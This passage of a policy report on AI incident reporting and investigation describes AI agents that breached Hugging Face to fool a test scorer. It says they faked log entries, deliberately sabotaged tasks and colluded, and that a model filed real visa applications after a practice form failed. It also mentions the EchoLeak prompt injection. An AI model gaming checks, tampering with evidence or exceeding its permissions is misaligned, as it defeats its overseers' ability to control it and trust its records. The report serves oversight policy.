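| Screen | Serious reports | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Serious reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |
| Stricter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 2% | 10 | 7 | 20 | 26% | 3 |
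| Looser: catches 99%, wrongly flags 30% | 10 | 9.9 | 297 | 3% | 0.1 |
| First screen applied twice | 10 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% | 1.9 |
| First screen, more serious reports | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |

Giving all 108 flagged reports in the first case a full technical analysis, at the 300 hours each assumed earlier, would require 19 analysts, who would spend most of their time on false alarms. Having an analyst take a quick second look at each flag takes much less time. The fourth row shows the benefit if the software and the analyst make independent mistakes. But if both rely on the same bland paragraph from the company's lawyers, they will tend to miss the same things. The second look should therefore use new information, such as a phone call to the engineer who found the problem.

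The agency should set its screening threshold by weighing the harm of missing a serious incident against the time wasted on a false alarm. If missing a serious incident is as bad as wasting 500 quick looks, the agency should look at any report with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being serious, even if most of those reports turn out to be false alarms. Analysts who see eleven false alarms for every real incident may start to skim, so managers should tell them what ratio to expect and check some of their work.

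Legislators also affect the base rate, because lowering the reporting threshold brings in more minor events. The same screen that is right half the time at the base rate in the last row is right 8 percent of the time at the rate in the first. Near-miss reports are still worth accepting, since a report that needs no action today can later become part of a pattern. But the screen should decide only which reports people read first, and the agency should keep and index the rest.

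In the first case, one of the 892 reports that the screen didn't flag is serious. Rereading a random 45 of them would have only about a one in twenty chance of finding it. But over several years, such samples would give the agency a rough idea of how many serious reports its screen misses.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA has long distributed safety information with little sorting. Since 2016, its Automated Indicator Sharing program (AIS) has let government agencies, companies and foreign partners exchange cyber threat indicators for free, from machine to machine. An indicator is a piece of technical evidence, such as the internet address of a server that hackers use. Participants submit indicators in a standard format. Software checks each one for personal information and passes doubtful cases to a person. CISA then removes the sender's name and distributes the indicator. The recipient's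 security software can block the address without anyone reading the indicator.

The 2015 information-sharing act required inspectors general to review this kind of sharing every two years, so AIS has an unusually long audit record. The yearly figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). (DHS OIG is the office of the department's inspector general.)

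| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
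| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In a 2020 report on 2017 and 2018, the DHS inspector general concluded that the program's information wasn't good enough to reduce cyber threats effectively, although the program had seemed to be thriving until then. Too few participants contributed indicators, and CISA lacked the staff to recruit and train more participants.

Two years later, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found much the same, drawing on interviews with three federal and five other participants. Most indicators arrived without enough context to act on. A recipient might get an internet address with no explanation of why it was suspicious or whether it still was. Some indicators were false positives, including addresses that turned out to be known and harmless, and a participant that trusted them could block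 legitimate traffic.

The auditors gave several reasons. AIS had few fields for describing an indicator, and CISA restricted some of the useful ones or made them optional. Some federal agencies didn't label their submissions as they had agreed to. Smaller organizations could write up a threat in an email but didn't have the staff or tools to convert it into the format AIS required. CISA had also cut two contractor posts from the program in August 2021.

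CISA couldn't show how much it was sharing. It told the auditors that volume had grown by 162 percent between 2019 and 2020, but its staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask contractors for a total. They had lost their reporting dashboard in 2018, when the program office ran short of people. The auditors tried to trace the numbers themselves but got contradictory documents, including two diagrams that showed data flowing in different directions. They couldn't verify the 12 million in the table for 2020.

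In March 2022 CISA upgraded the system, adding more room for context and a score that showed whether other sources supported an indicator. Recipients could use the score to filter out weak indicators, but the auditors pointed out that the upgrade did nothing to verify the totals.

By then the program was shrinking. The Record's account of the inspector general's 2024 report gives two main causes. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants who supplied data, and an unnamed federal agency had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system. That agency had contributed about 9 million indicators, according to DHS OIG.

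The yearly figures suggest two separate declines. In 2021 the number of participants halved but volume fell by only 18 percent, so most of those that left had probably contributed little. In 2022 the number of participants fell by 10 percent but volume fell by 92 percent, because the main contributor had left. The auditors' reasons explain the second decline well but the first less well, since poor outreach hardly accounts for 31 of 52 federal participants leaving in one year. Some may have switched to receiving the data indirectly through another CISA service.

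Volume recovered in 2024, but again because of one participant. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public feed and 83 percent in the federal one. Without it, the two feeds would have totaled about 1.5 million indicators. The platform added more than 4 million indicators to each feed, so the total may well count many of them twice.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which is more per year than the latest allocation for NIST's AI center. It is hard to say whether the program is worth that, because only ten of the 135 participants the auditors asked for their views replied, all of them private organizations. Those ten found it useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to AIS were probably the least likely to answer. CISA officials said that participants could handle the volume but had trouble picking out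 what mattered to their own sector.

### A more favorable review

Seven inspectors general, including the one for DHS, also jointly review information sharing, and their findings have been more favorable. Government Executive's *Watchdog finds ‘sufficient’ cyber threat sharing at agencies, but barriers remain* (2024) reported that sharing within the government had improved in 2021 and 2022, the same two years in which AIS volume fell 93 percent. Their next review, the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), compiled by the intelligence community's inspector general's office (IC OIG), found further improvement in 2023 and 2024. The inspectors general judged agencies' policies sufficient and their sharing generally timely and adequate.

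These findings contradict the DHS audits less than they seem to. The joint reviews cover every channel, including email, briefings and a top-secret system unrelated to AIS. They also mainly check whether agencies did what the act requires, while the DHS auditors asked recipients whether they could use what AIS sent them. In the joint review, sharing counts as timely if it happens as quickly as operationally possible, and a slow agency can meet that standard.

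The details in the joint reviews are also less positive than the overall verdicts. Treasury's security center said that some information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Commerce Department complained that many AIS indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. The Energy Department described "information-sharing fatigue" among companies that received too many indicators. According to *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, the earlier review criticized AIS for sending everyone a single feed that was hard to sort.

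Five or six frontier developers would supply most of an AI agency's reports, so the agency would start with a weakness that AIS developed only later. If one of them stopped volunteering information, the total could fall by half without AI becoming any safer. The agency should therefore track each developer's reports separately and ask why when one stops reporting. It should also require reporters to give the context that AIS made optional, such as why they think an event matters, when it last happened and how sure they are.

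### Fusion centers

After the September 11 attacks, states and cities set up more than 70 fusion centers so that police, federal agents and others could pool information about threats. The Department of Homeland Security posted its own officers to many of them, and the officers drafted intelligence reports for the department to distribute.

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year inquiry into the centers. Its staff reviewed 610 draft reports from a 13-month period in 2009 and 2010. DHS had cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated rules on privacy and civil liberties. It had published 386 unclassified reports, of which only 94 had any connection to terrorism. Some of the 94 repeated old press releases or news stories, and others duplicated information that the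 FBI already distributed faster.

Many reports also came out late, typically by months and sometimes by nearly a year. The investigators couldn't find any that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. They also couldn't establish what the centers cost, because DHS's estimates of federal spending since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

The civil-liberties problems were serious. DHS reviewers stopped 40 draft reports over concerns about the rights or privacy of the people in them. One described a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members to be polite when the police stopped them. DHS kept copies of cancelled drafts, possibly in breach of the Privacy Act. Its officers had received about a week of training before they started reporting on Americans, and those who repeatedly wrote useless or improper reports faced no penalty.

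DHS called the subcommittee's findings out of date, inaccurate and misleading. Other defenders of the centers, including Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the parent committee, argued that the investigators had judged the centers only by their formal reports to Washington, when much of their work was helping state and local police. They cited the Colorado center, which helped the FBI in 2009 with the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway. The year after the subcommittee's report, staff of the House Homeland Security Committee visited dozens of centers and viewed them more favorably, though they also wanted improvements.

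The defenders have a point about scope, and data from 2010 couldn't show what the centers were like in late 2012. But the defenders didn't really answer the criticism of the written reports, and an AI agency will mostly have written reports to work with.

Part of the delay came from a longer review that DHS introduced in 2009 to protect civil liberties. The review stopped most of the improper drafts, but it also held up hundreds of others. An AI agency will face a similar choice between speed and privacy, because a developer's account of how somebody misused a model may include that person's private conversations. The agency could let a few analysts read the original report immediately and do the privacy review before sharing anything with other agencies. If a report fails the review, the agency should delete the personal details instead of filing them.

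### Linking reports of the same event

A single AI failure can produce several reports, such as from the developer, a company that uses the model, a victim and an employee. The reports may disagree or use different names for the same system. Staff should link reports of the same failure and keep them all. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, in which air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7 percent that came from other sources.

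Reports are easiest to link when they include exact details. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had each given an agency the times and addresses in their logs, a simple program could probably have connected the two reports. A reporting form should ask for times in a single time zone, the addresses of the systems involved and the name of the underlying model, since a company that uses a chatbot may know only its brand name. NIST still lists incident information sharing among its areas for future work, so agencies have a chance to agree on these fields before each has its own.

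When reports have no such details in common, software can compare what they say. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested this on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures whose editors link each new report to an incident by hand. Their data covered 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. The method works like this:

1. A small language model turns each report and each known incident into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text.
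2. A program measures the angle between the report's vector, *a*, and each incident's vector, *b*. The measure is (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and is near 0 when the texts are unrelated.
3. The program ranks the incidents by this score and shows an editor the closest ones.

The best language model put the right incident among its top three for 98 percent of the reports in the test, compared with 58 percent for keyword search. Using only titles cut the model's score to 77 percent, so even a short description helps a lot. Another language model scored 51 percent, below keyword search. The researchers ran the test on one computer with a consumer graphics card, so an agency could do the same without sending confidential reports to an outside company.

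An agency would probably score lower than 98 percent. The researchers split the reports at random, while an agency would receive them over time. When the researchers added training data in chronological order, the score dropped to 88 percent partway through and ended at 95 percent. Most of the reports were also news stories, which tend to name the company and describe the event fully, unlike a short statement that lawyers have edited.

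A bigger problem is that every report in the test belonged to an incident already on the list. The software never had to recognize that a report described something new, which is what an agency most needs to know. The software would need a minimum score below which it returns "no match", and the agency would have to test that cutoff separately.

Base rates also matter when software links related reports, because most pairs of reports are unrelated. A year's 400 reports make 79,800 possible pairs (400 × 399 ÷ 2). Suppose 40 of those pairs belong together. A program that found all 40 and wrongly linked one in a thousand of the others would produce about 80 false links, so only about a third of its links would be right. That error rate is manageable if an analyst checks each link, but the agency shouldn't let software merge reports by itself.

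### Missing denominators

Hoefer expects a large collection of reports to show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. But to calculate how often an incident happens, an agency also needs to know how many opportunities there were for it, such as how many hours a developer's agents ran. Suppose one developer reports 20 control incidents in a year in which its agents ran for 10 million hours, and another reports 5 in a year in which its agents ran for 500,000 hours. The first had 2 incidents per million hours and the second had 10, so the second had five times the rate despite reporting fewer incidents.

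OpenAI's clue about the unsolved test tasks depended on a figure of this kind. Unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks on the message board, which was striking because they made up only 22 percent of the test. Without the 22 percent figure, the 93 percent might only have meant that the test was very hard.

Developers could send an agency the number of hours their agents ran, the number of tasks the agents attempted and the share that a monitor covered, with separate figures for testing and public use. Developers may consider these figures trade secrets because they would reveal how fast a company is growing. Ranges would be enough for most purposes, in place of exact figures.

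Even a good denominator doesn't account for incidents that nobody notices. The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, what share the developer detects and what share of those it reports. If a company installs a better monitor and doubles the share it detects, its reported rate doubles even though its agents behave as before. A newspaper that ranked companies by reported incidents would penalize the one that looked hardest for incidents. The study of wildlife collisions estimated that 91 percent of them reached the FAA's systems. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, although a developer could get one by staging incidents and counting how many its monitors catch.

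The agency also has to decide what counts as one incident. Anthropic's model filed its 20 visa applications across May and August, which could count as 20 incidents, two, or one. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in the AI Incident Database, so counting reports would mostly measure journalists' interest. They caution that this sampling bias strongly affects the database's statistics. An agency's own figures should be less skewed if reporting is mandatory, but voluntary reports will have other biases. The agency should decide how to count incidents before it publishes a trend.

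### Classifying causes

Two reports can describe very different events that happened for the same reason, such as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's visa applications. A catalog of hacking techniques would cover only the breach, and software that compares wording would probably rate the two reports as dissimilar. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss causes that a report doesn't state explicitly. They leave testing large language models, which might do better, to future work.

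Yet in both cases an agent met an obstacle (a hard test question or a form that wouldn't load) and exceeded its limits instead of giving up. If that is the real connection, developers might be able to prevent both kinds of incident by training agents to stop and say they can't finish. Analysts are more likely to notice the connection if the reporting form asks what the agent was trying to do when it exceeded its limits and what was in its way.

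It helps to record what happened separately from why it happened. Facts can go into fixed categories, such as whether the agent used the internet or contacted an outsider. Suspected causes need a looser format that allows several causes at once, a level of confidence and "unknown", and the entries need to be easy to change. An agency that had filed OpenAI's early July incident under "misconfigured server" and closed the case would have counted a failure of training as an ordinary security mistake.

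Before relying on a set of categories, the agency should have two analysts independently classify the same reports. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the analysts agree on 70 percent of reports and chance alone would give 40 percent, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, which is mediocre. With agreement that low, a small yearly rise in the reports assigned to one cause could just reflect a change of analyst.

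Good categories can't supply facts that a report leaves out. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and found that only 48 had an official response from a developer, a company using the system or another party involved. News reports usually say who was harmed and whose product did it, but don't explain the failure in enough detail for other developers to avoid the same mistake. One exception is the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published detailed evidence, and a researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from the published accounts.

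## Independent investigation of serious incidents

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash was investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that finds out why planes, trains and other vehicles crash. The car's data showed that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the investigators found that Uber rarely checked whether its drivers were watching the road.

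An incident report from Uber could have truthfully said only that a car had hit a pedestrian and the driver hadn't braked in time. Analysts of incident reports compare many events using whatever the reporters sent. An investigator examines one event with access to all the evidence, reaches a finding on the causes and makes recommendations to particular organizations. Investigations are slow (the NTSB took 20 months over the Uber crash), so an agency has to save them for the events that matter most.

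### The Cyber Safety Review Board

For three years the United States had a similar body for computer security. DHS set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, on President Biden's orders, to review major cyber incidents. Its 15 initial members included a DHS under secretary as chair and a Google security executive as deputy chair. The others came from agencies such as the FBI and NSA and from companies and nonprofits. They served part-time alongside their regular jobs. MeriTalk reported that CISA managed, supported and funded the board.

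The board had no power to subpoena documents or witnesses. It completed three reviews:

- Log4j (July 2022). Countless programs use this free software to keep logs, and in late 2021 a flaw in it came to light that let attackers take over other people's machines. The board's main finding was that vulnerable copies would stay in use for a decade or longer.
- Lapsus$ (August 2023). This loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, got into large companies with simple tricks, such as persuading a phone company to transfer an employee's number to them. The board concluded that login codes sent by text message were too easy to steal.
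- Microsoft Exchange Online (April 2024). Hackers working for China had broken into Microsoft's email service. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented this and that its security culture was inadequate.

The Microsoft review was the most important. Hackers had forged logins with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

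The review also led Microsoft to correct its public account of the attack. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. It told the board two months later that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Without the review, other companies might have kept defending against the wrong problem.

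Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the report with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to order staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Greene helped design the board and later sat on it, so he isn't neutral, but he also criticizes it. He thinks the board shouldn't have reviewed Lapsus$, because the industry already knew the group well and the board had no special insight. He would also give the board limited power to compel cooperation. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, but the next company might not.

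Critics mostly objected to conflicts of interest. Members from the technology industry were often competitors, suppliers or customers of the companies under review, and Greene says recusals were frequent. Google's executive stepped aside as deputy chair for the Microsoft review. The government members had conflicts too. Biden ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several federal agencies through a software update, but the board never reviewed it. A thorough review would probably have had to examine why agencies with seats on the board had missed the attack.

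Greene considers the board's closeness to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. In late 2024 the board was starting to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US phone networks, while CISA was still helping the victims. The victims worried that CISA would pass what they told it to the board. Greene spent months assuring them that it wouldn't, and found that companies were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies. An AI agency that both receives reports and investigates developers would have the same problem. The agency could partly avoid this by referring serious events to a separate investigator, which would collect its own evidence and have no automatic access to the original report.

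The Cyber Safety Review Board never finished its Salt Typhoon review. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members on taking office in January 2025, with a memo that cited "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that DHS also dismissed the members of its other advisory boards, including one on AI safety and security.

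In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked DHS to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*). The administration left Biden's order in force but had appointed no members by September 2025, when Greene was writing. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a new board to cover cyber incidents and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

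### What the transportation board has that the cyber board lacked

Biden modeled the Cyber Safety Review Board only loosely on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB has around 400 full-time staff, so it doesn't have to borrow investigators from the companies it investigates. Between major accidents, its staff study trends, train people and track whether anyone has carried out earlier recommendations.

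NTSB investigators have the legal power to enter accident sites, examine records, test wreckage and issue subpoenas. They still need the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best. Under the NTSB's "party system", the manufacturer and the airline can help collect facts, but they can't send lawyers or insurers, and they have no part in deciding the cause. The NTSB enforces its rules for parties. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash for publishing details prematurely, although Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

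The NTSB also keeps its work separate from blame. Like NASA, it has no power over pilots' licenses, and it can't fine anyone. People suing for damages can't use its report as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators collected. If a crash looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over. The separation isn't complete, because a finding that a company neglected safety will embarrass it whatever the courts do.

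Congress created the NTSB by statute and gave its five members fixed terms. These protections became weaker when President Trump removed the vice chair in May 2025, but the NTSB kept working because its staff and its duty to investigate didn't depend on one member. An executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, so DHS could stop its work with a memo.

### What an AI investigator needs

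An air crash leaves wreckage. An AI incident may leave only records, most of which the developer controls and can delete. To work out which records matter, it helps to start with the possible causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group them into three categories:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback it got in training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
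- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

One incident will usually involve all three. When Anthropic's model filed visa applications on a live government website, the contextual factors were that a practice form didn't load and the model had access to the real one. The cognitive error was the decision to use the real form. The system factor was whatever in the model's training made it carry on when it should have stopped. Each suggests a different remedy. Anthropic could quickly block the real site, but that wouldn't change how the model behaves the next time a form fails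 to load.

Public information often isn't enough to identify the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker steal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out which, an investigator would need to see the model's reasoning.

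An investigator of an AI incident therefore needs five things:

1. Activity logs. These record what went into and came out of each part of the system, including the model's written reasoning, with times. The reasoning is useful evidence but doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.
2. System documentation. This covers how the developer trained the model and what it changed in each version, so that an investigator can check whether a recent update caused the problem.
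3. Tool records. These show what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the tool returned, and how the agent got access to it.
4. The model itself. Investigators may need to rerun the incident, which takes the same version with the same settings.
5. Attribution. There has to be a way to tell which agent took each action, especially if hundreds were running at once.

Developers can't put all this in an incident report, and some of it is private. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers include redacted logs in reports and give investigators the complete ones on request. Developers would store full logs for a default period, and extend it if an investigation begins. They would keep logs from riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money, for longer from the start.

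The length of the default period matters because an incident can go unnoticed for weeks. In 2025 Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they broke its rules. Anthropic took about 60 days to notice the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. It evidently still had the records it needed, but a company that deleted its test logs after 30 days would have had little left to investigate.

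### The investigation that OpenAI invited

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups urged the Trump administration to open an independent investigation with outside auditors, according to MeriTalk. The most detailed outside account so far has come instead from three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the six days they spent there over three visits in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it let them use about $400,000 worth of its models for free.

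OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed to seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some deliberately ruined their chances on their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the attack was outside their assignment, but over 90 percent of those already active on the board joined in.

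Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's technical report emphasizes that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold solutions to their test. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the required way. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of its target programs. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as success, but they believed that the scorer would also read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check, so the codes alone would have earned them a pass.

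How to prevent a similar incident depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have made the incident less likely by storing the answers more securely. If they were trying to make an impossible task look solved, it would help more to remove impossible tasks and train agents to report any that remain.

The agents' attempts to fool the scorer also damaged the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, in which the record showed one command but the agent had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious test fakes, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained enough control of the server to delete messages, though the investigators thought it unlikely that they had done so. To follow the October guidance on tamper-resistant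 logs, a developer should send a copy of each log to a machine the agents can't reach.

The table compares what the investigators got with what an AI investigator needs.

| Evidence | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but without times for individual actions |
| System documentation | Some background, part of which OpenAI redacted; how training produced the behavior was out of scope |
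| Tool records | A copy of the main message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| The model itself | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers |
| Attribution | None ready-made; they matched messages to transcripts and could trace well over 95 percent of the activity |

The investigators acknowledge that OpenAI was unusually open. They had planned a single two-day visit and at first worked from about 285 transcripts. When their drafts pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied over a thousand more. The extra time let them correct some basic errors. Until the third visit, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others.

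But the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill throughout. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, whereas their private report had more than 100. They say that the redactions they didn't flag removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. The NTSB doesn't face this pressure, because it can investigate a crash without the manufacturer's invitation.

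The investigators also couldn't read most of the evidence themselves, since a single transcript often ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had been.

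### What the investigation left open

The agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the most important questions. The investigators couldn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, how it responded, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. They also couldn't ask whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

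OpenAI covers some of this in its own technical report, which the investigators didn't see before it was published and didn't check. The report describes another missed warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity in the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using the software server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

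Yet the leaders who handled the server outage a week later didn't know the message board existed. An investigator with full access would ask who wrote up the June alert, who read it and why nobody connected the two events. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate its main findings. It retained the firm to assist its outside lawyers, which may help keep the findings out of court but makes it less likely that other developers will read them.

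### Making investigations compulsory

In September 2026, GovAI proposed that governments require independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, specify which data developers must preserve, and require more reliable ways to tell which agent did what. It considers the recent voluntary investigations useful but too limited. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended an independent agency to investigate AI incidents more than two years before the Hugging Face breach.

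The preservation rule is the easiest to defend, partly because text takes up little storage space. If a test runs 50,000 agents and each produces five million tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), the text would take up about one terabyte, at about four bytes per token.

50,000 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 1 terabyte

An ordinary external hard drive can hold that. Copies of whole servers would take up much more space, but a developer needs those only once it suspects an incident. Privacy is a good reason to delete customers' conversations quickly, but it hardly applies to tests that involved no customers. A year would be a reasonable minimum for keeping test logs. Anthropic's model filed its first visa applications in May, and the company disclosed them in October, so keeping logs for even six months would have left little time to investigate.

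The rule should cover models as well as logs. OpenAI locked away the main model in the Hugging Face breach but kept it. That was the right choice, because an investigator may need to run the model under supervision. Another developer might decide that deleting a dangerous model is safest.

Preserving evidence also lets investigators start later. Greene argues that a review should wait until an incident is over, because people who are still fighting an intrusion have no time for investigators. That makes sense if the evidence will still be there afterward. The investigator of an AI incident could order the developer to preserve everything on the first day and begin interviews weeks later.

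Working out which agent took an action depends partly on ordinary security. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the software server, so it was hard to tell from the server's records which agent had done what. Separate logins would make each agent's actions much easier to trace.

Victims have a harder time telling whose agents are attacking them. Developers could label the traffic that their agents send, but traffic from an escaped agent using a stranger's password may not carry the label. Hugging Face had no label to help it identify the attacker. The two companies connected their cases on July 20, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen passwords it had found. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of the passwords and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

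Compulsory investigations are more expensive. Four investigators working on a case for four months would cost $400,000, at the $300,000 a year per person assumed earlier for analysts. If they also used $400,000 worth of AI models, as Wijk and colleagues did, each case would cost $800,000 and three cases a year would cost $2.4 million. That is over a fifth of the current budget of NIST's AI center, but very little compared with what the developers spend. The law could require developers to supply the computing for free, since a small agency might otherwise drop a line of inquiry to save money.

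Trade secrets are a more serious objection, because the most sensitive information may also be the most relevant. OpenAI redacted details of how it had trained the main model, and the training is one of the most likely places to find the cause. But investigators can be allowed to see a secret without being free to publish it. Federal law allows the NTSB to publish a trade secret only to protect health and safety, and only after giving the company a chance to comment. An AI investigator could work under the same rule. Most importantly, the agency would have the final word on redactions instead of the company.

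The shortage of investigators is probably the hardest problem. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to investigate thoroughly. Three cases a year would need only about four full-time people, but they would have to be among the few who can interpret agents' records, and some would have ties to the company under investigation. Greene suggests letting a review board add temporary voting members for a particular case, which would help when the board lacks expertise or members recuse themselves. The agency could also copy the NTSB's party system and have the developer's engineers explain the facts without giving them a say in the conclusions. With so few people, the agency can't take on many cases, so it would have to investigate only the most alarming of the near misses that GovAI includes.

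Somebody also has to decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate. The cyber board had wide discretion and skipped SolarWinds. A statute could require an investigation whenever agents run code on another organization's systems without permission, copy their own weights or contribute to a death, and leave other cases to the investigator's judgment. The developer shouldn't be able to veto the decision to investigate or the questions the investigator asks.

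In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed such a body, a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A board limited to hacking could investigate the Hugging Face breach, but not the visa applications or the false police tip.

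## Turning findings into warnings

An investigation can take months, and other developers may run into the same danger before it ends. An agency therefore has to send many warnings on partial evidence. In late May 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's teams knew that its agents were passing messages and reaching the internet, but nobody could yet explain why. An agency that received this news would have had five decisions to make:

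1. Is the evidence strong enough? Logs would show that the agents had done these things. That is enough to warn others that it can happen, provided the warning admits that the cause is unknown.
2. Who needs it? Mainly other companies and testing groups that run agents in sealed-off computers.
3. What must the agency remove? OpenAI's name, any working passwords and the exact route to the internet.
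4. What should recipients do? They could check whether agents in separate tests can write to the same server. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA later recommended using infrastructure only once and limiting agents to their intended channels of communication.
5. Who may release it? A named duty officer, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

How much evidence the agency needs depends on who will get the warning, because a false alarm costs more when more people have to respond to it. Suppose a warning goes to six developers, and each spends 40 hours checking its systems, for a total of 240 hours. If the danger is real, it would cause an incident that takes 6,000 hours to clean up, and the warning has a 50 percent chance of preventing it. The warning is worth sending if the probability *p* that the danger is real satisfies:

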